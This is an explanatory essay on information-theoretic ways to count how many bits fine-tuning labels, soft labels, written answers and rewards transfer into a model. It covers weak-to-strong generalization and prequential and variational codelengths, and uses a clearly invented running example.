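# Measuring how much information a training signal transfers into a model

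## What it means for a training signal to transfer information

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training for a model that has already learned from a very large body of general data. In this round the model sees inputs, such as questions, along with a training signal, which may be class labels, written answers, or rewards for its own attempts. The model's behaviour changes, partly because of information in the signal. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to answer a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. But "how much information a signal transferred into a model" can mean quite different quantities, and their values for the same training run can differ by a factor of thousands.

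### The weak-to-strong experiment

A model trained on a partly wrong signal can still do better than the signal. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this experimentally at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned with people supervising models far more capable than themselves, which is hard to study directly, so they used a small model in place of the human.

The experiment trains three models. A small pretrained model learns a task from gold labels, meaning labels known to be correct, and becomes the supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of questions and gets some of them wrong. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on these weak labels. Finally a second copy of the large model trains on gold labels, and its score serves as the ceiling: what the large model manages when nobody feeds it errors. Burns and colleagues sum up the outcome in one ratio,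 the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 1 means the student trained on weak labels did as well as its copy trained on gold labels, and a PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor.

On 22 language classification tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% for some pairs of similar size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest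 supervisor and largest student. EleutherAI, a research group, replicated the setup and found possible signs of a consistent benefit from a similar confidence term, but not from the other changes it tried.

Burns and colleagues hypothesize that a student can outperform the labels it learns from because pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task. On this view, the supervisor teaches the student nothing new, and the labels only need to "elicit what the strong model already knows". As some evidence for this, a prompt with five worked examples did about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the tasks for their largest models, so the ability must already have been easy to elicit. But they caution that questions much like the test questions probably appeared in the pretraining data, at least indirectly, and that abilities no human text displays may be harder to elicit.

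The training objective, however, rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, including their errors. With unlimited labels, the student should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels often rose at first, then dropped well before the end of a single pass through the data. A good result therefore depends on the student learning only part of the signal, which raises the question of how much information it learned and what kind.

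### An invented example

Some concrete numbers will help with the arithmetic from here on. All of them are invented.

For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 yes/no questions, half with the correct answer yes and half no. The supervisor's weak labels are correct on 8,000 questions (80%) and wrong on 2,000. The errors split evenly between the two answers, so the weak labels are also half yes and half no. Before training, the student assigns each answer a probability of 50% on every question. After training on the weak labels, it answers 88% of new questions correctly, while a copy trained on gold labels reaches 96%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (88 − 80) / (96 − 80) = 0.5.

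This example simplifies the real experiment in two ways. Its labels are a plain yes or no, whereas Burns and colleagues used soft labels (the supervisor's probabilities) for their language tasks. It also doesn't specify *which* 2,000 questions the supervisor gets wrong. In the real experiment the errors depend on the input, so a student could learn their pattern, which it couldn't do if the errors were random.

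### Why accuracy is not enough

The student in the example improves from 50% to 88%. It may have had the ability all along and only needed to learn what kind of answer counts, or it may have built the ability from the labels. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call the first case eliciting and the second teaching, and point out that the usual metrics do not cleanly distinguish them. In both cases, the model can start from the same score, and its accuracy can rise as the data grows.

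A student can achieve a positive PGR, ending up above the labels it learned from, without any elicitation. If the wrong labels fall at random, a student that starts with no knowledge of the task can average them out and still finish above 80%, much as averaging many readings from a noisy thermometer gives an accurate temperature. Errors that depend on the input are much harder to average away, so this objection is weaker against the actual experiment than against the invented one, though it still has some force.

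The difference between eliciting a latent ability and teaching an absent one matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues argue that someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, while the barrier to teaching an absent one is higher and more predictable. The difference also matters for supervision, because a person can plausibly elicit an ability that they lack themselves, but it is much less clear how they could teach it to a model.

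Counting bits offers another way to tell whether training elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one, because eliciting should take few bits and teaching should take many. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments that fit this expectation. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A low count is evidence of latent ability that accuracy does not provide, but it isn't proof, because a very simple rule also takes few bits to teach from scratch.

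### Probability as codelength

Suppose two people hold identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and one of them wants to send the other the answers. They can agree on a code that spends few bits on answers the model considers likely and many on answers it considers unlikely. The best such code spends

codelength of y = −log₂ p(y)

bits on an answer y to which the model gave probability p(y). An answer at 50% costs 1 bit and one at 25% costs 2. At 80% the cost is 0.32 bits, and at 20% it is 2.32. Fractions of a bit make sense because a technique called arithmetic coding packs a long run of answers together, with an overhead small enough to ignore. Nobody has to run the coder, either: the model's probabilities already give the length.

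Entropy is the average codelength when the code uses the true probabilities, and no code can do better on average:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72.

Cross-entropy is the average codelength when the answers follow one distribution p and the code relies on another, q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

Codelength is the loss that most classifiers minimize in training, so an ordinary training log already records it. It depends on confidence as well as correctness. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence needs an average of 0.72 bits per answer. A model that is right equally often but always states 99% confidence needs 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit needed by the untrained student, which gives each of the two possible answers a 50% probability.

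The gap between cross-entropy and entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the price of using the wrong distribution:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

For the overconfident model, the KL divergence is 0.62 bits per answer. If the labels stay fixed, their entropy does too, so training that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The formula can also compare two models. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, average it over questions to measure how far a student disagrees with its supervisor, a quantity also known as misfit. The order of the two distributions affects the result, so a reported KL figure is hard to interpret without its direction. For example, D is 0.28 bits with 80/20 first and 50/50 second, and 0.32 bits with the order reversed.

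Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. In the example, a correct answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the supervisor's errors fall at random, its label leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. A label that is right four times in five therefore carries little more than a quarter of what a correct label carries, which is lower than most people would guess.

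If these logarithms use base *e* instead of base 2, the unit is the nat. Training software nearly always reports loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. On balanced yes/no questions, a model that has learned nothing has a logged loss of 0.693, or 1 bit. A logged loss of 0.50 is 0.72 bits.

Entropy and mutual information are properties of distributions, but an experimenter has only one dataset and one trained model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) address this using compression. They define the information in a string as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No procedure can compute that length exactly, so they estimate it by the string's codelength under a model, which is again −log₂ p. Donoway and colleagues treat the total from a single run as an estimate of an average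 over many possible datasets, and suggest reporting its variance, especially when the dataset is small.

### Four things called "information transferred"

With these definitions it is possible to say what people might mean by the phrase.

When people say that a training signal transfers information, they may mean the information the signal contains, which is the number of bits needed to send its labels. This number depends on the student as well as the labels, since a student that can already predict a label gets nothing new from it. If the student learns along the way, each label must be encoded before the student trains on it, and the total number of bits is called the prequential codelength.

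They may mean the bits that the student absorbs and can use on questions it has never seen. Donoway and colleagues set out to measure this quantity, and it is probably what most people have in mind.

A student can also memorize bits about particular training examples that help with nothing else. Counting these bits requires an estimate of how well a model could do without having seen the example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues) illustrates why with a training example that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later produces all 31 digits may have stored them, or it may have learned to multiply. The paper therefore counts as memorized only the bits that the trained model saves over a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the data. The distinction is easier to make in an artificial language. In *Generalization and Memorization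 along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), perfect knowledge of the grammar still leaves 20.93 bits of uncertainty in a string, because the order and the choice of words within each category are random. If a model needs fewer bits than that to encode a string from its training data, it has stored something about that string.

Lastly, they may mean how much the student's behaviour changes, measured as its KL divergence from the base model. This measure does not indicate whether the change was an improvement.

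The four differ in two extreme cases, both simplified from toy models by Donoway and colleagues. In the first, somebody labels the 10,000 questions by coin flip, and the student memorizes every label but stays at 50/50 on new questions. In the second, the answers are coded as A and B, with no indication of which letter means yes. This student can answer every question correctly as yes or no but has no basis for choosing a letter, so it also starts at 50/50. It then sees a single correct label.

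| | 10,000 coin-flip labels | One correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the signal | 10,000 | 1 |
| Absorbed bits that help on new questions | 0 | 1 |
| Memorized bits | 10,000 | 0 |
| Movement of behaviour over 10,000 new questions, in bits | 0 | 10,000 |

The single label takes 1 bit to encode, and training on it moves the student from 50/50 to certainty on every question, a KL divergence of 1 bit per question. Another 9,999 correct labels would add nothing, because the student could already predict them all. The memorization figure of zero assumes that the reference model already encodes what the letters mean. If the reference were the untrained student, the one training label would count as a memorized bit.

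From cases like the second, Donoway and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that a single yes/no label can remove log₂ m bits of uncertainty about which of m rules holds, however little entropy the label has. This happens only when the label is surprising. Suppose eight rules are equally likely and just one predicts yes. The student gives yes a probability of one in eight, so a yes takes 3 bits to send and removes 3 bits of uncertainty. A no is far more likely, and it takes 0.19 bits to send and removes 0.19. On average the label removes 0.54 bits, and no yes/no label can average more than 1. Their own measure stays within this limit, since it never exceeds the codelength of the labels. A label that carries little information can still change behaviour a lot, because one choice between rules affects the answer to every question.

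The quantities also differ in ordinary fine-tuning. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) compared two ways of training the same small set of add-on weights on three-digit addition. One used written answers, and the other used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model learns only from rewards for answers it samples itself. At equal accuracy, the weights trained on written answers held about three times as much information specific to their training examples. Tan and colleagues also planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training records. Training on written answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits, while GRPO stored none because the model rarely or never sampled a secret and so had no reward to learn it from.

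## Counting the bits a training signal can supply

We can calculate some limits on information transfer before training, using the form of the signal and a rough estimate of how often the student would already answer correctly. Most of these limits are upper bounds, so the student may take in much less information than they allow.

### Class labels

A label that picks one of K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is its entropy when all the classes are equally likely. A yes/no label carries at most 1 bit, and a four-way multiple-choice label at most 2. Labels carry less on average when some classes are more likely than others. If 90% of the answers were yes, a label would average 0.47 bits. In the invented example, the weak labels are half yes and half no, so the 10,000 labels carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text take up on a disk.

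This total includes the supervisor's errors. In information theory, a supervisor that errs at random is a noisy channel. Course slides from CWI, a Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, illustrate such a channel with a faulty disk drive that gets each bit wrong with a fixed probability. If the supervisor's errors are random in this way, each weak label in the example carries 1 − H(0.2) = 0.278 bits about the correct answer, as calculated earlier.

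So the 10,000 labels carry about 2,780 bits about the truth, and the other 7,220 bits describe where the errors fall. A supervisor that is right 90% of the time makes half as many errors, and its labels carry nearly twice as much information about the truth (0.53 bits each).

The calculation assumes that every question is equally likely to be mislabeled and that nothing in the question predicts the error. Real supervisors break these assumptions because a small model makes more mistakes on hard questions. Suppose the supervisor answers 6,000 easy questions correctly and guesses on the 4,000 hard ones. It is still right 80% of the time, but if the student can tell the easy questions from the hard ones, the labels carry 6,000 bits about the truth, more than double the earlier figure.

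Systematic errors can push the count down instead. For example, the supervisor might answer yes whenever a question contains a certain word, a shortcut that works 80% of the time. A student might learn the shortcut from a few dozen labels, and the thousands that follow would add no information. The 2,780 bits are therefore a reference point for random noise, and a real supervisor could supply more or fewer.

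### Labels that a known model can recompute

Weak labels usually aren't random. If the supervisor always gives its most probable answer, it computes each label from the question, so anyone who has the supervisor and the questions can reproduce all 10,000 labels without receiving any bits.

Someone who lacks the supervisor may still be able to get it by receiving only a few bits. Donoway and colleagues describe two people who start with identical copies of a model and agree on the exact training procedure. If one sends the training labels, the other can rebuild the trained model, even if its weights would take billions of bits to send directly. They use this protocol to interpret the codelength of a student's labels, but it also works for a supervisor. Suppose somebody made the supervisor by fine-tuning a public model on 500 gold yes/no labels (another invented number). Sending those labels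 takes at most 500 bits. The receiver, who already has the public model and all the questions, can then rebuild the supervisor and recompute the 10,000 weak labels, or a million of them, without receiving any more bits.

Small numerical differences between machines could flip a few borderline labels, which the sender would have to correct. If the supervisor draws its labels at random from its probabilities, the draws add entropy unless the sender and receiver use the same random seed.

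The 500-bit description also means that the weak labels can give at most 500 bits of information about the truth to someone who already has the public model and the questions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly argues that if a designer conveys a goal in a message of k bits, k limits how much information the agent's reward function can contain about the true one. The earlier figure of 2,780 bits is larger because it assumed a receiver without the public model. For that receiver, the labels also carry some of what the small model learned in pretraining.

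The student doesn't have the supervisor's weights, and ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest description of the labels. Encoding the labels with the student's own predictions can take far more than 500 bits, so the length of the short description doesn't estimate how much information the student receives. But the short description does show that the entropy of a column of labels can overstate their information content by a factor of 20 or more.

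### Soft labels and written answers

A soft label gives the supervisor's probability for each answer, such as 95% yes. Its size in bits depends on how precisely the probability is stored: a 32-bit number nominally takes 32 bits, and a whole percentage takes at most 6.7. At any precision, a soft label on a yes/no question can carry at most 1 bit about the correct answer, because the answer itself contains no more than 1 bit.

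Soft labels can still carry more information about the truth than hard ones, because they show which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose the supervisor is 95% confident on half of the questions and 65% confident on the other half, and is right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 80%, as before. Each 95% label carries 0.71 bits about the truth and each 65% label carries 0.07. The average is 0.39 bits, or about 3,900 bits over the dataset, compared with 2,780 for hard labels. Any further bits in the soft labels describe the supervisor, for example which questions it finds difficult.

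A soft label can supply many more bits when there are many possible answers. A commenter on the Dwarkesh podcast's website notes that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, trained to match the move probabilities of a stronger version of itself that had more time to search. The commenter's rough estimate is that this gives hundreds of bits per rollout, while a win or loss gives at most one.

For written answers, the count is the number of tokens times the average codelength per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AIGI essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives rough figures for pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if you know how common each token is. A model that has learned to use the context needs only about 3. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article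 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a figure of around 1 bit per token for typical language-model datasets, depending on the dataset and model size.

Suppose the supervisor in the example writes a 200-token explanation with every answer. At 1 bit per token, the 10,000 explanations come to 2 million bits. The yes/no answers account for at most 10,000 of these, or 0.5%. Some of the rest may be useful reasoning, but most of it probably reflects wording, such as which synonym the supervisor chose or whether the explanation began with the conclusion. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or putting the answers into a standard form, when the aim is to study an ability.

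### Rewards

In reinforcement learning the student makes its own attempt at a task, called an episode, and typically receives a single reward at the end. If the reward is simply pass or fail and the student passes with probability p, the reward carries H(p) bits on average:

| Pass rate | Bits if the attempt passes | Bits if it fails | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
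| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A rare success is very informative, but it happens so seldom that it adds little information per attempt on average. By this count, the most useful tasks are those the student passes half the time, which is one reason to choose problems of medium difficulty or to have a game-playing program play against itself.

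*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) shows how little of an attempt the reward resolves. For a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the entropy of the model's answers splits exactly into three parts:

H(answer) = H(reward) + p · H(answer | pass) + (1 − p) · H(answer | fail)

If a student's answers to a question have 200 bits of entropy and half of them pass, the reward supplies 1 bit of information about the answer. The other 199 bits are variation among the passing answers and among the failing ones, which the reward does not measure.

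On a yes/no question, a reward carries as much information as a label, because if the checker rejects a yes, the answer must be no. In the running example, the student initially agrees with the weak labels half the time, so rewarding it for agreement supplies 1 bit per question, just as showing it the label would. When there are more possible answers, a reward carries less than a label. If the answer is a number from 1 to 1,024, a label supplies all 10 bits at once, while a right/wrong verdict on a first guess averages 0.011 bits, and a systematic guesser needs about 512 attempts on average. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports that 60 small training runs on a task of this kind matched the prediction. The post also likens the reward to being told "too high" or "too low", but that feedback would be far more informative, because each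 reply could halve the remaining range and 10 guesses would be enough.

The label always carries at least as much information as the verdict, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether an attempt was right. Comparing H(p) with −log₂ p, the codelength of the correct answer, can make the verdict seem to supply more. At a pass rate of 80%, H(p) is 0.72 bits and −log₂ p is 0.32 bits, but the first is an average over both outcomes and the second is the codelength of only one. If the student's probabilities are accurate, the label on a yes/no question also averages 0.72 bits.

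Schulman and colleagues turn this kind of count into an argument about training algorithms. In a policy gradient method, the model makes several attempts, and training then makes the better ones more likely. The update from one episode is

G = S · Adv

where S is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is a number for how much better the attempt scored than expected. S may have billions of entries, but it depends only on the model and its own attempt. Everything that the update reveals about the unknown reward function R must come through the advantage. Given everything that has happened in training so far,

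I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

The first step holds because computing G from S and Adv can't add information. The equality holds because S alone contains no information about R. The last step holds because a variable can't provide more information than its own entropy. If the advantage takes one of B values, the limit is log₂ B bits per episode, regardless of the attempt's length or the model's size. In its experiments, Thinking Machines subtracted the average reward of each group of attempts at the same problem, so the advantage could take many values. But the pass/fail results of a group determine all its advantages, so the group still supplies at most 1 bit per attempt.

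Their training on the MATH set of mathematics problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, for at most 320,000 bits. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, had 5.3 million episodes and so 5.3 million bits. The real figures would be lower. At a constant pass rate of 10%, for instance, the 320,000 bits would be about 150,000. A model that never passes gets no information from its rewards. Even at a pass rate of 1%, about 72% of groups of 32 attempts contain no success, and subtracting the group average from their rewards then leaves no update.

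Schulman and colleagues used the count to predict that reinforcement learning would need very few trainable weights. They tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. On mathematics problems, even the smallest version, with 3 million trainable weights, did as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument but is a weak test of it, because the experiment might well have come out the same if each episode had supplied 10 bits. The add-on could hold about 6 million bits, based on earlier research they cite, which found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight.

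The limit also depends on the algorithm. Thinking Machines point out that a model trained to predict what it observes during an episode could learn much more from that episode. An earlier paper, *Policy Information Capacity*, uses a related quantity, the mutual information between the model's parameters and the total reward in an episode, to measure how difficult a task is.

Ord's essay applies the count to the amount of computing used. When he wrote it in 2025, long reasoning tasks took more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or more. The figure late in pretraining is about 3 bits per token, so he concludes that reinforcement learning supplies between a thousand and a million times less information for the same amount of computing. He warns that these are maximums, which a model may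 not reach in either kind of training. A graded reward could raise the limit (to 32 bits for a 32-bit score), though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a reward.

### Why reinforcement learning works all the same

Reinforcement learning works surprisingly well on language models given how little information rewards carry. It can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes ten steps produce a clear gain. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 episodes per step, ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits.

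One explanation is that a reward measures success directly, so none of these bits are about wording. In supervised training on text, the model has to predict every word, and most words hardly affect whether an answer is correct. Ord similarly concedes that much internet text, such as the exact phrasing of a hasty comment, is of very little use to anyone.

A second part of the explanation is that a pretrained model already behaves much like the model the reward is meant to produce. If it has 1,024 ways of approaching a problem and one of them works, finding the right one takes only 10 bits. Learning a language from scratch would take far more, and a model that knew no language would hardly ever pass a test that could teach it one. This would explain why reinforcement learning works best on models that are already strong, and why developers first train a model on examples of the behaviour they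 want to reinforce. Ord suspects that, because bits are scarce, a model can become very good at the tasks it trains on while improving little at others.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides only limited evidence about whether relevance matters more than quantity. The loss covers every token, as in pretraining, yet the results tend to be worse than with policy gradients. However, the model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no outside information about the task. The only new information is which attempts passed, and at a pass rate of 1% that is 6.64 bits per successful attempt, whatever its length. The two methods therefore learn from much the same information, and the difference in results must come mainly from how they use it.

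The relevance argument also assumes that the rewards are correct. If the supervisor in the example assigns the rewards and errs at random, then at the start of training only 0.278 of each bit is about the truth, and the rest is about the supervisor's mistakes.

### Can one label supply many bits?

Donoway and colleagues also explain elicitation as choosing among rules that the model already has. In the January 2026 version of their paper, this explanation depends on the claim that one yes/no label can provide many bits.

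A single surprising yes/no label can supply more than one bit, as in the earlier case with eight rules, even though the average label cannot. The gap grows with the number of rules. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts yes, a yes supplies 10 bits, but the average label supplies 0.011 bits, the same as a pass/fail reward with a pass rate of 1 in 1,024.

The paper goes further and claims that the mutual information between a label Y and the rule h can be as large as log₂ m, where m is the number of rules, "even when H(Y) is small". This can't be right, because

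I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h) ≤ H(Y)

The label's remaining entropy once the rule is known can't be negative, so the average information a label gives about the rule never exceeds the label's entropy. The claim wrongly equates this average with the drop in uncertainty about the rule after one particular label, which can be much larger.

The formal version of the claim, Proposition 5.2, has a related problem. It concerns a learner with m equally likely rules and k possible labels, and it assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the same number of rules, m/k, predict each label. Together, these conditions give m/k = 1, so the number of rules must equal the number of labels. With yes/no labels, there can be only two rules, and the label supplies exactly 1 bit. The proposition contrasts the log₂ k bits that the example adds to excess description length (EDL, the paper's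 measure of absorbed information) with the log₂ m bits of uncertainty it removes, but under the proposition's own conditions the two are always equal. The appendix notes that they coincide when k = m but does not say that the conditions require this.

The paper states, without the second condition, that one example can add at most the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m to EDL. The case with 1,024 rules is a counterexample. The surprising yes takes 10 bits to encode, and the student then predicts every later label perfectly, so EDL is 10 bits, while the stated maximum is 1 bit. The limit holds on average if the student's probabilities are accurate.

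This is all consistent with the idea that a few labels can elicit an ability. Choosing among 1,024 rules takes 10 bits, which ten yes/no questions can supply if each one splits the remaining rules in half. No set of yes/no questions can do it in fewer than ten on average. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so even a million rules would need only about 20. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, each supplies at most 0.278 bits about the rule, so the student needs at least 36 labels to choose among the 1,024 rules, and probably somewhat more to be confident. In a dataset of 10,000 weak labels, nearly all would then come after the student had settled on a rule, and most of what they could still add would be information about the supervisor's errors.

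## Measuring the codelength of the labels given the student

The counts so far are mostly upper bounds. The prequential codelength measures how many bits the labels supply to a particular student. "Prequential" is a contraction of "predictive sequential", and the idea goes back to 1984 work by the statistician A. P. Dawid.

### Sending the labels one at a time

The method uses the same arrangement as the earlier example in which a receiver rebuilt the supervisor from 500 labels. This time the two people share the base model and the 10,000 questions, and only the sender has the weak labels. Their training recipe fixes the order of the questions, the learning rate and every other setting. The labels go across like this:

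1. The sender encodes the first label with the base model's probabilities. The receiver has the same probabilities and can decode it.
2. Both people train their copies of the model on that question and its label. They started from the same weights and follow the same recipe, so the copies stay identical.
3. The sender encodes the second label with the updated model, and both people train again.
4. They carry on in this way until the last label.

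The total is

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is question number i, yᵢ is its label, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the student's weights after training on the first i − 1 labels. If the student gives the first three labels probabilities of 50%, 60% and 75%, they cost 1, 0.74 and 0.42 bits.

As before, the receiver rebuilds the trained weights instead of receiving them, so the training recipe must also specify the random choices. Blier and Ollivier (2018) suggest in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the sender and receiver agree on a random seed beforehand. Steps such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, then give the same result for both.

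Memorizing labels doesn't lower the total, since the sender encodes each label before the student trains on it. Blier and Ollivier prove more generally that no model can be expected to compress random labels. For 10,000 coin flips, the chance of saving more than 21 bits is less than one in a million. The experimenter can therefore easily check the measurement by replacing the weak labels with coin flips. If the total still comes out well below 10,000 bits, there is a bug, most likely one that lets the student train on labels before the log records them.

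### Codes that send the weights

The more obvious way to encode labels with a trained model is a two-part code. The sender transmits the trained weights first and then the labels, encoded with those weights:

L = (bits for the weights) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The second part can be very short, but the first is very long. A network with a million weights takes 32 million bits at the standard 32 bits per weight. Even the smallest LoRA add-on in the Thinking Machines experiments, with 3 million weights, would take 48 million bits at 16 bits per weight to convey yes/no labels that fit into 10,000 bits.

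A variational code reduces this cost by sending the weights imprecisely. The two people agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is wide for any weight whose exact value hardly affects the predictions. The codelength is

L = D(β‖α) + (average codelength of the labels, over weights drawn from β)

so a weight that can be vague costs few bits.

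Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on the labels of MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The uniform code in the first row uses no model and gives all ten classes the same probability.

| Code | MNIST labels, kilobits | CIFAR-10 labels, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
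| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code needed only 4.10 kilobits for the MNIST labels. That is 0.021 of the uniform codelength, or about 0.07 bits per label, and it includes the cost of learning to read digits from scratch. The gap to the variational code surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimizes its own codelength directly, while the prequential code relies on ordinary training. (Their variational figure for MNIST isn't quite consistent, 22.2 kilobits in one place and 24.1 in another, but it is more than five times the prequential one either way.)

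Theory had given no reason to expect this. For well-behaved statistical models with d parameters and n labels, all three codes take about n·H(Y | X) + (d/2)·log₂ n bits. With a million parameters and 60,000 labels, the second term alone would be about 8 million bits, so the formula doesn't describe deep networks.

The 2018 result does not always hold, though. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that the two codes roughly agreed when they trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict grammatical properties from a language model's internal activations. For part-of-speech tags predicted from one layer, the variational code took 85 kilobits and the prequential code 96. They suspect that Blier and Ollivier's particular variational method caused the earlier gap.

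For a fine-tuned student, the best reason to prefer the prequential code is that it works with the training run as it is. A variational code requires a different kind of network layer and a different loss, so the experimenter would be measuring a different student.

### Recording the codelength of a language model

The simplest procedure uses the training log. Donoway and colleagues add up the batch losses, each measured before the model updates on that batch, during the first pass through the data only. Training software computes the loss to work out the update, so the logged value normally comes from the weights before the update. It is usually an average in nats, so the experimenter multiplies it by the number of labels in the batch and divides by ln 2 to get the total in bits. If the recipe uses dropout, it is better to score each batch separately with dropout switched off, because dropout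 makes the predictions worse.

Only losses from the first pass over the data count toward the codelength, because on later passes the student has already trained on every label and its loss partly reflects memorization. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which studies how much structure a model with limited computing power can find in data, points out that first-pass losses in effect estimate the loss on test data.

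This procedure takes almost no extra work, but it misses any improvement after the first pass through the data. Many fine-tuning runs make several passes, so the final student may be considerably better than the one measured in the first-pass log, which has trained on each label at most once.

Retraining on growing blocks of data avoids the problem. Voita and Titov's version, which they call the online code, is a good model to follow. They divide the data into blocks and encode the first block with the uniform code. They train a classifier on this block until it stops improving and use it to encode the second block. Then they train a new classifier on both blocks together, use it to encode the third, and so on. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the last label, and p_s is the model trained on the first t_s labels, the codelength for K classes is

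L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ pₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where s runs from 1 to S − 1 and the inner sum covers the labels between tₛ and tₛ₊₁. For a fine-tuned student, each retraining should start again from the base model, and the base model can encode the first block.

Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 50% and then 100% of the data. With 10,000 labels, this requires ten training runs, the smallest on 10 labels and the largest on 5,000. The ten training sets add up to about 10,000 labels, so if every run makes the same number of passes over its training set, the whole measurement takes about as much compute as one run on the full dataset.

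A third option lies between the log and the blocks. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) keep training the same model as each new batch arrives, but also train it on a sample of earlier examples. Only the new labels count towards the codelength. For the same amount of compute, this replay usually produced shorter codes than retraining on blocks, except on CIFAR-100 at large compute budgets. Replay suits someone who wants the shortest code available, but it needs more care when the aim is to describe an existing fine-tuning recipe, because adding replay changes the recipe.

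### The running example

In the invented example, the experimenter uses three blocks, which end at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels:

| Labels | Student that encodes them | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | base model | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101 to 1,000 | trained on the first 100 | 0.90 | 810 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | trained on the first 1,000 | 0.76 | 6,840 |
| All | | 0.775 | 7,750 |

The base model assigns each answer a probability of 50% on every question, so each of the first 100 labels takes 1 bit to encode. Encoding all the weak labels takes 7,750 bits, compared with 10,000 under the uniform code.

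The codelength is the area under a curve that plots the bits the student needs for the next label against the number of labels it has trained on. On this graph, the three rows of the table are rectangles with widths of 100, 900 and 9,000. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, divide the area in two at the curve's final level. The part below that level is the number of bits the labels would take with the finished model. The part above it is the extra bits needed because the student was still learning, and they treat it as the length of a description of the model itself. In this sense a simple model is one that a network learns from few examples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the same division but calls it heuristic. The total codelength and the codelength with the finished model are both only upper bounds on the shortest possible description,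 and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything.

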